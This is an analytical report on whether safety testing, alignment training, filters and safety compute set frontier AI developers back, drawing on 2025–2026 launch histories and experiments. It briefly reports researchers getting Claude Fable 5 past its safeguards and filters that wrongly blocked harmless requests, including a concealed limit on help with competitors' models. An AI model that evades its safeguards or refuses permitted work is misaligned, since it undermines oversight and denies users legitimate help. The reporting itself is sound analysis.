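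Tests that run alongside other work delay a launch mainly when they find problems late. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model could help people create bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic released the model on February 24, so any delay must have been short.

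### Two models that waited

The clearest example of safety testing delaying a launch is OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI had already postponed it once for a reason unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that the company delayed the model in June 2025 because its researchers had found "something unexpected and quite amazing".

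In July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman again postponed the launch of OpenAI's open-weight model, a week before it was due, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark explaining the high standard: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model on August 5 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), a delay of 18 to 22 days from the planned week. The delay had little effect on OpenAI's position at the frontier, because its much stronger GPT-5 came out two days later.

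Safety concerns held back Claude Mythos Preview much more. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. They found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, the company announced that it would give the model only to a small number of partners, for cyberdefense. Anthropic says in the system card that its safety framework did not require this decision.

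Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the public, on June 9, which was 105 days after its staff started using Mythos. The company spent part of that time building safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

If Mythos Preview was already better than OpenAI's best public model in April, Anthropic's restraint kept it out of first place for about two months. But OpenAI, which led during those months, has the second-best safety grade, and Fable 5 still took first place when it came out. In the rankings, the delay therefore only changed which of two relatively cautious companies was ahead.

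### Late and missing system cards

A late system card can mean that the tests were late or only that the developer was slow to write them up. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025 without a card, while claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", according to Fortune (2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A governance expert quoted by Fortune called the six-page card "meager". A longer report appeared in late June.

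Google told Nolan (2025) that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model, but it didn't say when (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Sixty British lawmakers asked the company to publish exact testing dates for future models. Unlike the card's date, these would show whether the tests came before the launch. Late testing is a real possibility. Trout cites reports of leading developers that tested models for dangerous capabilities only after releasing them.

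Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, the same day that OpenAI released o3. If Google had held the launch until the card was out, Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led the ECI alone. This gives the market version some support, as does xAI's late card for Grok 4. But a six-page card takes only days to write. If the tests were already complete, Google could have launched a few days later with the card and kept almost all of its 16-day lead.

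OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card and apparently never planned one, according to AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI therefore can't have gained the lead by omitting the card, and the omission doesn't prove that it skipped the tests. A weaker model is less likely to have new dangerous capabilities, but it can still have weaker safeguards, so OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card is only partly convincing.

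### Delays imposed by the US government

On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners that has fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

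Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed a small group of organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The restrictions ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

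OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 from June 26 to July 9 at the government's request. The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both the best safety grades and the most capable models, so either could explain these delays. Capability is the better explanation, because the government was worried about the models' hacking ability. Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 came out in the same week as GPT-5.6, and the Center for AI Safety mentions no government delay for either. Their developers, xAI and Meta, have worse safety grades, but both models were also behind the frontier.

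Anthropic's caution may still have drawn some of the government's attention. The company had described Mythos's hacking skills in detail, and officials might have worried less if it had published less. A better test would be a model that leads in hacking but comes from a company with a poor safety grade. If the government delayed that model too, it would be clear that delays result from leading in hacking. An American order can't stop a Chinese launch, though, so Moonshot could release Kimi K3 on July 16 without waiting for US officials.

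The suspension also shows how caution can save time, because a company that finds a weakness before launch can fix it without withdrawing the product from customers. But more testing might not have prevented this suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that internal and outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and argued that the government's standard would stop nearly all new frontier launches.

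### What a delay costs

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR estimated that the task length at which AI models succeed half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If progress is smooth, the frontier's task length grows during a delay of t months by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

Two weeks is 0.46 months, so the task length that frontier models can handle grows by a factor of 1.09, or 9%, in that time. Over six months, it grows by a factor of 3.2. Suppose a company finishes a model that can handle 20-hour tasks just as the frontier reaches that level. The frontier will be at about 22 hours if the company launches two weeks later, and about 63 hours if it waits six months.

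The table applies the formula to the delays described above and compares them with the lag of the best open-weight models, which is about three months.

| Delay | Growth of the frontier's task length | Delay as a share of the open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% | 1% |
| 2 weeks, about as long as for GPT-5.6 | 9% | 15% |
| 19 days, Fable 5's suspension | 13% | 21% |
| 3 weeks, about as long as for gpt-oss | 14% | 23% |
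| 3 months, the lag itself | 78% | 100% |
| 6 months, as for GPT-4 | 217% | 200% |

The effect of a two-week delay is too small to show up reliably in METR's measurements. In January, METR (2026) put the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its best estimate, so a 9% difference would fall within the margin of error. A leader that waited two weeks would also keep most of its advantage over open-weight developers.

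After a six-month delay, however, the company would launch about three months behind the best open-weight models, which could by then handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its own model could. Such delays used to set a company back less. From 2019 to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, so it grew by a factor of only 1.8 in six months. OpenAI's long wait with GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how long a company can wait now without falling too far behind.

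The open-weight lag also overstates how long a leading company can delay a launch and stay first, because the leading companies are much closer to one another. Google's two periods at the top of the ECI lasted 16 and 23 days. Two more weeks of testing would have cut them to 2 and 9 days. Ordinary testing can therefore decide which leading company is first in a given month, but it is far too short for most careless developers to catch up.

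### Research during a delay

Before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Researchers could then use the model to write code and run experiments while the public waited 105 days for Fable 5. By the formula above, a one-day delay forgoes 0.6% growth in task length, and a 105-day delay forgoes 94%.

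OpenAI also uses its new models for research. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI said when it launched GPT-5.6 that the model was speeding up the company's own work, and reported that it scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal index of how well models help to build their successors. For the capability version of the claim, the relevant delay is therefore how long the company's own researchers wait for a new model.

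A delay still affects research somewhat. Lost sales can mean less money for chips, and the company learns less from its users. OpenAI, for example, took most of the requests for one part of GPT-4's safety training from users of its earlier models. The staff Anthropic moved to Fable 5's safeguards had to leave other work. The government's order of June 12 could have slowed research more directly, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

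A company loses less by delaying a launch if it can use the model internally, but some dangers remain. Before the public release, the model can damage the company's systems, or an employee can misuse it. If a company finished all its tests before wide internal use, as Meta did with outside tests of Muse Spark, its researchers would have to wait too. The delay to their work would depend on how much the new model helps them. If Mythos made Anthropic's researchers 20% faster than the previous model did, keeping it from them for the 42 days before April 7 would have set their work back by about a week.

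## What safety work costs in performance and computing power

Safety work can weaken a model or use chips that would otherwise have trained a better one. Experiments that compare a model with and without a safety measure come closest to isolating these effects, because the developer and the base model stay the same.

### The alignment tax

Researchers can measure the safety tax, also called the alignment tax, by testing a model twice. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as

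tax = performance before safety training − performance after it

If the model does as well or better afterwards, the tax is zero.

In 2021, Anthropic researchers discussed the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when it is trained to be helpful and safe, in an early study of language assistants. OpenAI measured such a loss in 2022 in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After OpenAI trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, its scores fell on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text during this training recovered much of the loss. The same year, Anthropic found that training on people's ratings weakened its small models but not its large ones. People rated the answers for helpfulness as well as safety, so neither result shows the effect of safety training alone.

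### Experiments on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen model. They trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, going through the set five times. In one version, every answer was a short, fixed train of thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the answers came from the SafeChain dataset and contained long reasoning.

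The table shows each model's accuracy on the science test GPQA and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Model | GPQA: before | GPQA: after short refusals | GPQA: after SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | Harmful answers: after short refusals | Harmful answers: after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
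| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Training on short refusals made the models much safer but much worse at reasoning. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, the accuracy of s1.1-32B fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original Qwen model's 40.8%. With SafeChain, it fell only to 56.3%. A model trained on the same short train of thought thousands of times probably learns to reason less on every task.

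Huang and colleagues' results give reasons to doubt their conclusion that the tradeoff between safety and performance seems unavoidable. Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it safer, so at least some of the loss comes from poor training rather than from safety. The DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain, although it became only slightly safer. SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar-looking text does less damage.

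A later experiment supports that explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote safety examples to resemble the target model's own writing. Compared with ordinary training on the same examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on the short refusals and by 21.2% on another dataset, while the models stayed as safe. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from their usual output. The improvements are measured against models that ordinary safety training had already weakened, so they don't show that the loss disappeared.

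Researchers disagree about whether some loss of performance is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that it is, and that even the best remedies leave a slight loss. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) says that the loss is partly recoverable and that safety training sometimes improves a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

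The larger losses probably overstate what a frontier developer would face. Huang and colleagues did the safety training last, without mixing in reasoning problems. DeepSeek mixed the two in R1's final stage, and R1's mathematics score rose slightly. Huang and colleagues' training also took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so a company that saw its model's accuracy halve would change the training method and try again.

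Researchers can also remove a safety measure from a finished model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this with four models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, editing their weights to remove refusals and then comparing the two versions of each model in several languages. This method can measure how much refusals reduce performance, but it can't restore anything the model failed to learn while being trained to refuse.

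### Kimi K3.1 Pro without the hacking data

Moonshot made a similar comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. It removed hacking material from two stages of training but left in the general programming tasks, according to Maier.

The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. The removal lowered the success rate from 90.5% to 81.0%, but the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3.

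The 81% score is disappointing for anyone worried about misuse, because it is still a high success rate for a model that anyone can download. It also shows that Moonshot lost little by taking the precaution, mainly its place in a ranking of hacking skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The removal therefore put Moonshot's model behind a competitor that it would otherwise have beaten.

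K3.1 Pro did very well in general ability. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot published no general scores for the version trained on all the data, which might have done slightly better, but K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison.

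### What filters cost

Filters don't change the model's weights, so their drawbacks appear in the service that customers use. One drawback is that they need extra computing power. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its first filters of this kind added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. In January 2026 it said a new design had reduced the increase to about 1%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes such a design for guarding against hacking. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic using numbers that Claude has already computed while processing the request. If the probe flags a request, a separate language model examines it, and both results are used to decide whether to block it. If the separate model cost a tenth as much to run as Claude and examined one request in twenty, it would add only 0.5% to the cost of computing.

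Wrongly blocked requests are now the larger problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but users complained that the filters blocked even harmless greetings (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). When a filter triggers, the request usually goes to an older Claude model, so the customer still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

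The average loss across all customers is small. If 5% of sessions ran entirely on Claude Opus 4.8, which is 4.8 points below Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average session would lose about a quarter of a point. The loss is much greater for customers who work in the filtered fields. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Fable 5.1 performs no better than Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, although without the filters it built a working attack on a version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts.

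Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most ordinary health questions now reach Fable 5, but professional drug research still doesn't. Fable 5.1, released in September, blocks fewer harmless security requests than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the stronger model. Fable 5.1 lets customers search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often part of an attack.

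The crude filters let Anthropic launch Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for precise ones would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. A developer can therefore avoid some of the delay from testing and safeguards if it accepts annoyed customers for a while, and it can improve the filters while it earns money.

Some restrictions also hinder competitors, so the performance lost to them should not be attributed entirely to safety. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without showing users when the limit applied. Anthropic apologized, made the restriction visible, and warned that its filters might block a larger number of harmless requests while it refined them.

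### Safety's share of staff and computing power

Developers publish very little about how much they spend on safety. The best figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026 (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Serving paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing. If all the rest went to research, safety received about 4% of the total. That week may not be typical, and both safety percentages depend on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

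OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. After two years at that rate, 20% of the original amount would be about 2% of the new total.

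Reliable figures for safety staff are even scarcer. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at publications instead, using a language model to classify them by title. But publications are a poor guide to effort, because a company may publish most of its safety research and keep its best training methods secret.

### How much progress 10% of the computing power buys

If a developer's training computing grows by a factor of g each year and it diverts a share d to safety, it reaches any given amount of training computing later by

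delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − d)) / ln g

If computing grows fourfold a year and 10% is diverted, the delay is 0.105 / 1.386 = 0.076 years, or four weeks. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on computing grew at about that rate from mid-2025 to mid-2026, doubling roughly every six months. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's growth could slow from threefold to about 2.5-fold a year by 2027. These rates cover all of a company's computing, so they are only a rough guide to training.

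| Share diverted to safety | Delay at 4× growth a year | Delay at 3× | Delay at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, Anthropic's share of research computing | 2.3 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 10% | 4.0 weeks | 5.0 weeks | 6.0 weeks |
| 20%, the share in OpenAI's pledge | 8.4 weeks | 10.6 weeks | 12.7 weeks |
| One third, which Bengio and colleagues urged for research budgets in 2024 | 15.3 weeks | 19.3 weeks | 23.1 weeks |

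Slower growth lengthens the delay from safety work, because the company takes longer to replace the diverted chips. Better training methods shorten the delay. If they also made each chip three times as productive every year, it would fall from four weeks to about two.

A company that always diverts 10% stays four weeks behind where it would have been, and the delay grows only if having weaker models slows its research. Gan models that effect for a future in which AI does much of the research. In this model, a company that cuts capability research from 50% to about 41% of its computing finishes an 18-month period of rapid progress about five weeks late.

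With equal chips and staff, a company that spent nothing on safety could gain about four weeks on one that spent 10%. That is longer than either of Google DeepMind's periods at the top of the Epoch index, so the capability version of the claim has some support here. But the gain depends on the difference in safety spending, and against Anthropic's 6% it would be little more than two weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was nine weeks behind the frontier when its weights came out, so a four-week gain wouldn't have put even the best open-weight developer in front.

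A developer can also move chips from serving customers to safety work. In Gan's model, a company can raise safety's share from 5% to almost 15% this way without delaying its research. It then has less computing power to sell, which hurts its market position but not its capability.

### Hiring, culture and the choice of research

All of these comparisons hold the company fixed and change one measure, so they miss caution's effects on the company itself. The most important of these may be on hiring. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the OpenAI team that was promised the 20%, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. If caution attracts strong researchers, it could improve a company's models by more than any alignment tax weakens them. It could also drive away people who dislike reviews and want to release their work quickly.

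The effect of culture is just as hard to test. A habit of looking for failures may help engineers find faults unrelated to safety, or it may slow every decision.

Caution also affects which research a company attempts. Training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, came partly from safety researchers and made chatbots far more useful. But a cautious company might reject a more efficient way for models to reason because people couldn't read the reasoning. It could lose more from that decision than from any filter, but nobody could measure the loss because the company would never have built the other model.

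## Other explanations and the studies that could separate them

The experiments on safety training and filters compare a model with another version of itself. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because the companies with the best safety grades also tend to have more chips and money. A confounder that makes cautious companies more capable can hide a real advantage of carelessness, while one that makes careless companies more capable can make carelessness look more advantageous than it is.

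### Computing power and money

Computing power is probably the most important confounder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of it five American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Company | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Safety grade, Summer 2026 | Best ECI, June 2026 |
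|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 2.28 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.01 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.66 | 157.7 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.32 | 152.6 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 0.65 | 152.1 |

Computing power predicts the capability ranking of these five companies almost perfectly, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the wrong order. Safety grades predict it equally well, with only Anthropic and OpenAI in the wrong order. The ranking therefore can't show whether computing power or caution put the leaders ahead.

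Other evidence points to chips as an explanation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that computing power accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. A tenfold increase in computing power multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, by about 2.2.

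OpenAI had 2.8 times as much computing power as xAI. If their training runs differed in the same proportion, a model that scored 50% at xAI would score about 59% at OpenAI. By the same formula, diverting 10% of a company's computing power to safety would lower a score of 50% to 49.1%. The difference in computing power therefore makes caution look better for performance than it is, and in this example its effect is about ten times as large as the loss from safety work.

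Money has a similar effect, since it pays for both chips and safety staff. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of that year, including $183 million on such computing. If Z.ai kept to that rate all year, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on it. xAI is an exception because it had plenty of money and a failing safety grade, so in its case money makes carelessness look more effective than it is.

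A researcher can also adjust for too much. Suppose a careless company launches early, attracts investors and buys more chips with their money. The market version of the claim predicts this, but a study that compares only companies with equal funding would hide it. Researchers should instead adjust for the money and chips a company had before its precautions changed.

### Talent, age and data

Differences in talent probably also make caution look more helpful than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. But if some researchers join Anthropic because it is cautious, their work is a benefit of caution, and a study that adjusts for talent would leave out that benefit.

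Older companies have had more time to build both models and safety teams. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot all started in 2023. Age therefore makes the link between caution and leading the frontier look stronger than it is, though not by much, since Anthropic has the best safety grade and was founded only in 2021.

Differences in data can bias the comparison in either direction. The leaders learn from large numbers of paying customers, which makes caution look more helpful than it is. Distillation has the opposite effect, because the developers accused of copying Claude mostly have low safety grades or none. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. It guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier with several times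 less computing power. Cursor's data helped xAI in the same way, without any copying from rivals.

### Export controls, openness and regulation

American export controls make more cautious developers look stronger by comparison, because the controls limit the chips available to Chinese developers, and all the graded Chinese developers have low grades. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the whole country has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.6 times what OpenAI alone used.

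| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in foreign data centers, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for each Chinese developer. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The upper end of that range looks too high for the largest Chinese companies. If Alibaba had a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power, it would have only about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of China's total.

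The controls have also changed repeatedly. The US restricted its best chips in October 2022, extended the ban to slightly weaker versions a year later, and loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, but has since stopped shipping them without explaining why. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that in November the US also tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers. Those data centers are the largest source in the table.

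Openness makes caution look more helpful to capability than it is, because most open-weight developers have low safety grades and publishing their methods makes it harder for them to keep a lead. In Gan's model, no lab can get ahead if all of them publish their findings immediately. Openness also biases comparisons of usage, but in favor of less cautious developers, because people choose open-weight models for their price and flexibility.

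National regulation biases the comparison in both directions. California's heaviest duties apply to companies with large models and high revenue, so the law requires more safety documents from companies that are already ahead. This makes the leaders look more cautious. Chinese rules have a small opposite effect because they raise the grades of companies that trail the frontier. Governments can also hold back the leaders directly, as the US did with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and this makes cautious companies look slower.

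### Whether leading causes caution

Leading can make a company cautious, because the leader is the first to build models with dangerous abilities. A developer whose model can barely write a working program has little reason to spend months testing whether it can hack.

Leaders can also afford more safety work. Suppose a thorough testing program costs $50 million a year for a company of any size. That would have been about 0.5% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but 8% of Z.ai's. Both effects make caution look more helpful to a company's position than it is, because the company adds precautions after it has taken the lead.

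The effect would be even stronger if safety research required a frontier model, because trailing companies would be unable to do it. An analysis of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 suggests that trailing companies could do most of this research. A language model scored how much the main result of each paper or post depended on access to frontier models, and 477 of them had enough evidence for a score.

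| Dependence on frontier models | All scored contributions | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but weren't essential | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier model essential | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Frontier models were essential to only 13 of the 477 contributions. They were essential to 8.9% of the work on controlling and monitoring models, and none of the 43 theoretical papers needed them. Stronger models helped with 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks.

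Leading companies contributed to 36% of the research whose authors' affiliations are known, and to 52% of the most-cited research. This doesn't prove that access to better models made their research better, because famous companies may attract more citations for work of the same quality.

Lagging behind the frontier is a poor excuse for doing no safety research, but a better one for running fewer tests of dangerous capabilities, because those tests concern the developer's own model.

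### Whether close rivals reduce caution

Competition can also make a company less cautious, as the weakened pledges to pause suggest. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The study doesn't establish that competition caused these changes.

This kind of reverse causation can bias a comparison either way. If a leader cuts its tests because its lead has shrunk, low caution will coincide with small leads and may appear to have caused them. If a company that has fallen behind cuts its tests, buys more chips and recovers, researchers may attribute the recovery to low caution when the chips caused it.

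Checking which change came first helps but doesn't establish the cause. A company may shorten its tests because it expects a rival's launch next month. The tests would then be cut before the company's lead shrank, even though the rival caused both changes.

### Companies missing from the comparison

Failed companies tend to drop out of the record. According to youngju.dev (2026), the Chinese developer 01.AI restructured in 2025 and Baichuan moved into healthcare. The AI Safety Index covers neither company, but Mertens and colleagues count 01.AI among the ten major developers in their data. It is unclear how cautious either company was.

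Suppose that 20 careless and 4 cautious companies start out, and 2 of each reach the frontier. The success rate is 10% for the careless companies and 50% for the cautious ones, but a researcher who looks only at the frontier sees two of each and concludes that caution makes no difference. Leaving out the companies that failed makes carelessness look better than it is in this example, but it would do the same for caution if cautious companies failed more often, or if some were so cautious that they never released a model.

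Safety ratings have a related problem, because they mostly cover companies that are already prominent. These companies differ little in capability, which tends to make any real relationship between capability and caution look weaker. But the Future of Life Institute also rates DeepSeek and Mistral, which have the lowest grades and the weakest models, and including them strengthens the link.

A study with a better sample would follow every company that had trained a large model by a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, including those that later gave up.

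### A regression and the data it needs

A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For this question, a researcher could adapt the equation that Mertens and colleagues used:

capability(i, t) = β × caution(i, t−1) + γ × ln compute(i, t−1) + company effect(i) + period effect(t) + error

Here i is the company and t is the half-year. Caution and computing power come from the previous half-year, so they precede the result. The company effect accounts for everything about a company that stays the same, such as its founding date and nationality. The period effect accounts for whatever changes for all companies at once, such as a new published method or a stricter panel of graders.

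This comparison shows only whether, after a company becomes more or less cautious, its models improve faster or more slowly than its own history and the general trend would predict. If the claim is right, β should be negative. If the researcher uses lag instead of capability, β should be positive, because more caution would leave a company further behind.

Company effects matter because some developers may be consistently careful or careless, whatever their position. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that a player's first choice was linked to later ones in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

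There are far too few observations. The four editions of the AI Safety Index contain about 30 grades. Mistral has only one, which adds nothing because its company effect would fit that grade exactly. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only five companies, so far all American. A researcher could use its year-end figures, and estimates for the months between, to match computing power to the first three editions. That would give 15 observations for estimating nine quantities: β, γ, five company effects and two period effects.

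A rough formula gives the number of half-yearly changes needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

n = (2.8 × spread of capability changes / (spread of grade changes × size of the effect))²

Between the last two editions, companies' changes had a standard deviation of about 4.6 ECI points for capability and 0.26 for safety grades. If raising a company's grade by one full point took 10% of its computing power, its models would be delayed by about four weeks, or 1.1 ECI points at the recent rate of progress. Detecting an effect that small would take about 2,000 such changes. Nine companies produce 18 a year, so the study would take more than a century. If adjusting for computing power halved the unexplained standard deviation, it would still take 28 years.

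A large effect would be much easier to find. If a full grade point lowered a company's ECI score by 10 points, about 25 changes would be enough to detect it. A regression could therefore soon test whether caution sets a company back by about eight months, but it can't realistically detect a delay of a few weeks.

Counting individual models instead of companies would help less than it seems to, because all of a company's models in a given half-year share one safety grade. Models also differ for many other reasons. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and date. Measured in exam scores, that gap is about 35 times the effect of diverting 10% of computing power to safety.

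### Studies of policy changes and new laws

One stronger design compares companies before and after they change their safety policies. Suppose a company relaxes its tests and its lag falls from 60 days to 40, while the lag of companies that changed nothing falls from 90 to 80. The general trend accounts for 10 of the first company's 20-day drop, so at most 10 days could be due to the relaxed tests.

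Zhu's collection contains much of the data needed, with 43 versions of frameworks from 12 developers. Seven developers have published at least two labelled versions, which gives 19 before-and-after pairs. Anthropic accounts for eight pairs and xAI for four, so the result would depend heavily on these two companies.

A researcher would also have to compare the texts directly, since developers did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes in their own accounts. The study also needs dated records of actual tests, because a new text doesn't always change what staff do. It should exclude changes that a company made because a rival was catching up.

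Disclosure laws avoid part of this problem, because legislators choose the date. Researchers could use California's SB 53 to measure the effect of disclosure if several similar companies fell just above and just below its thresholds for revenue and computing power. The companies are now too far apart. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the $500 million threshold and Anthropic's was nine times the threshold, so a comparison would reflect many differences besides the law. Researchers would also have to check that covered companies tested more after the law took effect, since a company can comply by publishing tests it already ran.

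The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers another test. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race. If less caution does help developers lead, and the audits result in more safety work, developers that didn't sign should gain on those that did. But the Chinese developers lost access to some American chips within two months of the signing, which could hide any gain. Mistral also didn't sign and wasn't subject to the chip restrictions, but one company is too few for a study.

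### Studies of delays and testing time

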